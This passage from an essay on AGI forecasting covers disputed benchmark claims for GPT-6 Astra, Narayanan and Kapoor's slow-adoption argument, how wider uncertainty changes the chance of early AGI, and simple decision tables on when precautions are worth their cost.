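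Forecasts still vary widely. In July 2026 the forecast on the harder of Metaculus's two questions about general AI was 2032. Superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave 2047, but for a stricter definition that requires AI to beat nearly all professionals at every mainly non-physical occupation. The 15-year gap is partly due to the different definitions, which now also complicate the question of whether AGI already exists.

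### Has somebody built it?

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and the ARC Prize Foundation published the model's scores on ARC-AGI-3 the same day. This test puts a system into unfamiliar environments where it must work out what to do, and people can solve all of them. When the test came out in March, the best AI score was about 0.5 percent. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its moves. It scored 99.9 percent with a second harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

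OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, and some newspapers took this as the arrival of AGI. ARC Prize uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. The gap between the scores raises a question of definition similar to the one about Waymo's remote staff. People also use notebooks, so it seems reasonable to let a machine manage its memory with special software. But if engineers have to adapt that software to each new kind of task, some of the system's generality comes from their work.

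Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, also disputed that Astra is AGI. The first prediction in his earlier *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* was that nobody would reach AGI in 2026 or 2027. By his own count, 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 had been correct. Conceding would spoil that record, and OpenAI benefits from a generous reading of its scores, so neither is a neutral judge.

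OpenAI's other announcements are better evidence about whether Astra is AGI than the argument over harnesses. Three days after Astra's release, the company said it had achieved an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people setting the priorities. A person still had to step in on more than half of its successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028. If AGI means a system that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, this schedule implies that Astra falls short, because research is a cognitive task.

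People who use a looser definition can reasonably say that the run of failures ended in 2026. A careful forecaster in 1956 would not have been astonished by that, since Davidson's central value for the first-trial probability, 1/300 a year, gives a 70/369 (19 percent) chance of success within 70 years. By that definition, Simon, who expected machines to do any human work by 1980, would have been about 46 years too early, and Minsky about 30.

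## What kind of caution the record supports

The history of failed AI projects might be a reason to expect AGI later, to be less sure when it will come, or to guard against harm before it does. Each conclusion needs its own argument. The first lowers the probability of very early AGI, while the second raises it.

### The case for doubting early dates

The best current case for caution relies less on failed AI projects than on how slowly successful inventions spread. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people decide to use the products, and organizations and laws change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster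 invention does little to speed up the others.

Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. The large gains came after factory owners rebuilt their plants around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI may be following a similar path. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours involved it.

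New methods take longer to come into use where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods several decades old. A newer program for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its results in the developer's tests partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

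They use the early history of AI to illustrate what they call false summits. Researchers pass a test they had taken for the peak, discover what the test left out, and see a higher peak behind it. After engineers built programmable computers, the Dartmouth generation thought AGI was close. People now say the last step is scaling, or better agents, or learning from fewer examples, and any of these may turn out to be many steps. Language models, for instance, can already learn from a few examples, but only for a limited set of tasks.

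False summits are a good reason to doubt that the next breakthrough will be the last one needed. The argument about slow adoption is about how soon AI will affect the economy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they expect slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", and that they don't think disappointment with a new model should win anyone over to their view. A forecaster could accept everything they say about adoption and still expect AGI in 2030, with little changed by 2031. Their case is therefore strong against early dates for economic transformation but much weaker against early dates for AGI.

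Software engineering is the hardest test of their view so far, because AI is furthest along there and few regulations restrict its use. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026) divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, and argues that AI mainly speeds up the building. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says AI already writes most code while the number of employed engineers is still growing. He thinks the other two parts of the job have expanded to fill the time saved.

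His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked whether this was only a stage, since later systems might learn to choose the problems and check the results. If AGI means a machine that can do virtually any cognitive task, it could do both, and only the need for a person to be accountable would remain. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related objection, that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI doesn't belong with past technologies. The early years of a fast transformation and a slow one can look the same.

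Narayanan and Kapoor also made two roughly testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first has held up only narrowly, since the best AI forecasters of 2026 were about as good as professionals. On the second, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind, because people often give to charity willingly.

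### Counting the same failures twice

Suppose a researcher's first guess is that AGI is eight years away. She knows how badly earlier guesses turned out, so she doubles hers and publishes a forecast of 16 years. A reader who knows the same history doubles it again, to 32. Together they have quadrupled the estimate, although each thought the past failures justified only doubling it.

Many forecasters since the 1970s have probably made the first correction themselves. The largest group in Michie's 1972 survey already expected to wait more than 50 years, and the panel at the 1984 AI conference worried openly about repeating the 1960s. Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that recent forecasters were repeating the old mistakes would justify a fresh discount, but it relied on a flawed comparison.

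The results since 2006 also suggest that survey forecasts need no further correction. Company leaders' forecasts still need it, perhaps because these leaders have products to sell and little reason to make the correction themselves. For enthusiasts who publish their own forecasts, adding a decade or less to the predicted date is probably enough.

Before adjusting a forecast for past failures, a reader can check whether the forecaster already accounted for them. There is room for a correction if the forecaster extrapolated a trend without considering those failures. Davidson started from them, so correcting his forecast again would count them twice. Their effect on his forecast was also modest, since at his central setting, 64 failed years reduced the chance of AGI in the following 16 years by less than a fifth.

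### What wider uncertainty does to early dates

Armstrong and Sotala advised less certainty about any predicted date, partly because forecasts usually depend on unstated assumptions. Stating those assumptions makes the forecast conditional on all of them, so it rules out fewer possible futures than it first seemed to.

This weakens confident pessimism too. Armstrong and Sotala discuss an argument by Bruce Edmonds, who built on a mathematical result to show that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. His conclusion has almost no bearing on AGI, despite seeming to rule it out, because a program could still beat every human in every situation a human would ever meet.

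The table shows how wider uncertainty changes a forecast for the near future. The first two rows are for forecasters who both give a median wait of 20 years from the end of 2026. One is 80 percent sure that the wait will be between 10 and 40 years, and the other is 80 percent sure that it will be between 4 and 100 years, a factor of five each way. In both forecasts, the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. The third row adds a forecaster who has the same factor of five but a median of 40 years.

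| Forecast | Median wait | 80 percent range | Chance of AGI within 5 years | Chance of a wait over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20 years | 10 to 40 years | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Wide | 20 years | 4 to 100 years | 13% | 23% |
| Wide and later | 40 years | 8 to 200 years | 4.9% | 43% |

Widening the range without moving the median makes AGI within five years about 26 times as likely. Doubling the median as well removes much of that increase, but the chance is still about nine times that of the narrow forecast. To bring it back to 0.5 percent while keeping the wide range, the forecaster would have to move the median to 125 years.

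The effect reverses for someone who expects AGI very soon. If the median wait is three years, going from the narrow range to the wide one lowers the chance of AGI within five years from 83 to 66 percent. Widening a forecast around a fixed median moves the chance of AGI by any date toward 50 percent. A wider forecast should therefore reduce the confidence of both a company leader who promises AGI in three years and a skeptic who has almost ruled it out for the next five.

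People draw two conflicting lessons from this history. The bad record of predictions of an imminent breakthrough is a reason to put less probability on the next few years, while the view that nobody can forecast this well is usually a reason to put more there. A forecaster can account for both by widening the range and placing most of the added probability in later years, as in the third row. But someone who cites past failures as a reason for humility cannot then use them to treat early AGI as practically impossible.

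### Why a low probability does not settle what to do

Whether to take a precaution depends on its cost, the harm it would prevent, and the chance that it will be needed. The table gives invented costs, in billions of dollars, for a precaution that would prevent all the harm from AGI if AGI arrived in the next five years.

| | AGI arrives within five years | AGI does not arrive within five years |
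|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 500 | 0 |

Acting costs 10 whether or not AGI arrives. Waiting costs an average of 500 times the chance of AGI, so acting is better on average if that chance is above 2 percent. The narrow forecaster, at 0.5 percent, should therefore wait, while the forecaster in the last row of the earlier table, at 4.9 percent, should act, even though the second forecaster's median date for AGI is 20 years later. With these costs, a person's median date is a poor guide to whether they should want precautions.

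One academic reviewer of Davidson's work had a more basic objection. He did not find the probability of AGI by 2036 very interesting in itself, because it matters for making decisions, and averaging many models into one number hides how little confidence anyone has in it. He preferred a rule based on regret, meaning how much worse a choice turns out than the best one available. In the table, acting can be at most 10 worse than waiting, while waiting can be 490 worse than acting, so someone who wants to limit the worst regret will act.

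On its own, that rule would justify a precaution against any disaster that sounds bad enough, however unlikely. The reviewer's version therefore multiplies each model's regret by a weight for its plausibility. The result can then depend on how the forecaster counts the models. If one of 100 equally plausible models predicts AGI within five years, it has the same weight as each of the others, and the rule favors acting. If the forecaster merges the other 99 into one model with 99 times the weight, the regret from waiting shrinks to 490/99, or about 5, and the rule favors waiting. The reviewer is right that a single number conceals a lack of confidence, but his alternative also requires judgment.

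Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for AI risk. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that a sound probability needs either a class of similar past events, as with car accidents, or an exact model, as with poker. They find neither for AI catastrophes and note that people's estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. The costs are uncertain too, and a policy meant to reduce the risk might increase it.

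They are two of the leading skeptics about rapid change, but they recommend taking many precautions now. Some are "no regret" policies, which should help whatever AI turns out to be: early warning systems, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. Avoiding probabilities is harder when policies conflict. They advise governments to cautiously promote competition and openly released models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. To give that advice, they must think such an AI is fairly unlikely to arrive soon, even if they don't put a number on it.

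Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about slow adoption doesn't make misuse less urgent. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt AI. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids, many of them poorly defended, to face real danger from AI-assisted attacks. Deciding whether to protect them doesn't require predicting when AGI will arrive.

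### The price of false alarms

The opposing argument is that acting too early often does more harm than supporters of early action acknowledge. Someone who takes precautions whenever the chance of a disaster is about 5 percent should expect 19 of every 20 precautions to turn out unnecessary. That can be a sensible policy, like insurance, but the public sees a long series of warnings about disasters that didn't happen. If the lost trust from a false alarm adds a loss of 20, the expected loss from acting at 4.9 percent is about 29, against 24 for waiting, so waiting becomes the better choice.

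Some warnings about AI have already failed to come true. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model that November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse so far. Narayanan and Kapoor list the fear that AI would soon manipulate elections among the widely predicted risks that have not materialized. People who warn about AI could lose their audience if they exaggerate, just as its developers lost funding after exaggerated promises.

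A false alarm does not prove that acting on it was a bad decision. In 1976 the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu that never spread widely, and stopped after some of them developed a rare paralysis. Officials were responding to an outbreak on an army base and could not have known that it would end there. Even so, the program harmed people and damaged confidence in public health.

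Restrictions on technology can also block something valuable. The United States once limited exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, on the theory that criminals would use it to hide their messages. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

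In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast these cases with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, even though governments could control enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck because the main techniques are public and rivals can catch up within months. Governments that rely on keeping powerful models scarce would need ever stricter controls, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat them.

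Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, which helps against bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. The two admit that resilience takes money and cooperation across many agencies, which the American government is not very good at. Delaying the release of a dangerous model by a few months could still be useful if defenders spend the time repairing their systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept some arrangements of that kind.

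Planning for the wrong disaster wastes money too. In the Persuasion interview, Narayanan complains that if everyone expects a complete transformation within a year or two, retraining looks pointless and a universal basic income seems like the smallest adequate response. That is a good argument against acting on one extreme forecast, but a weaker one against cheap, reversible measures, which governments can drop if the forecast fails.

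### Forecasts that nobody can score

A good track record would help people decide which warnings and reassurances to trust, but long-range forecasters rarely leave one. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a search for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. The search found no large, varied collection of forecasts that was free of serious problems.

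Vague wording is the most obvious obstacle to checking old forecasts. A forecaster wrote in 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can compare with the actual figure of about 370. Another predicted in 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". It is unclear how many robot services count as "many" or whether Deep Blue counts as a high-IQ machine.

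Even precise forecasts can be impossible to judge. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is an excellent result if they gave each a 50 percent chance and a terrible one if they gave each 90 percent, but most long-range forecasters don't state probabilities. Their forecasts also seldom have a simple baseline for comparison, such as extending the previous trend, so an impressive score may only mean that the questions were easy.

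Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by asking experts carefully worded questions with fixed answers. But when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so his "long-term" results mostly cover three to five years. People cite them to show that experts do little better than chance over that period, but Open Philanthropy found that accuracy declined less than this claim suggests. Nobody has good evidence on whether experts can forecast technology 20 years ahead.

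This should trouble confident skeptics as much as optimists, because skeptics' predictions can also be hard to test. The prediction that AGI will never arrive could be proven wrong but never confirmed, because there is always more time. The prediction that transformation will take decades has no date on which it clearly becomes false. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that people may not know whether someone has built AGI, even after the fact. They also predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform" trained forecasters, but people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully", as they partly acknowledge.

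Making a question precise can also leave out what people wanted to know. Metaculus users gave a 95 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, on a question that measures parity with exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor object that exam results do not show whether AI can replace professional workers.

Waiting for events to settle the matter is also slow. Suppose a skeptic gives AGI a 5 percent chance in the next ten years and an optimist gives it 50 percent. If ten years pass without AGI, the odds that the skeptic has the better model rise by a factor of only 1.9 (0.95/0.50). If AGI arrives, those odds fall by a factor of ten. A skeptic who has been right for a decade has therefore earned some trust, but much less than the long run of correct predictions suggests.

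Both sides could learn more by forecasting something that people measure every year, such as the share of working hours in which people use generative AI. Slow adoption and rapid transformation imply very different figures for 2030. The two sides would have to agree on which survey to use, and each would have to state a range and a probability now.
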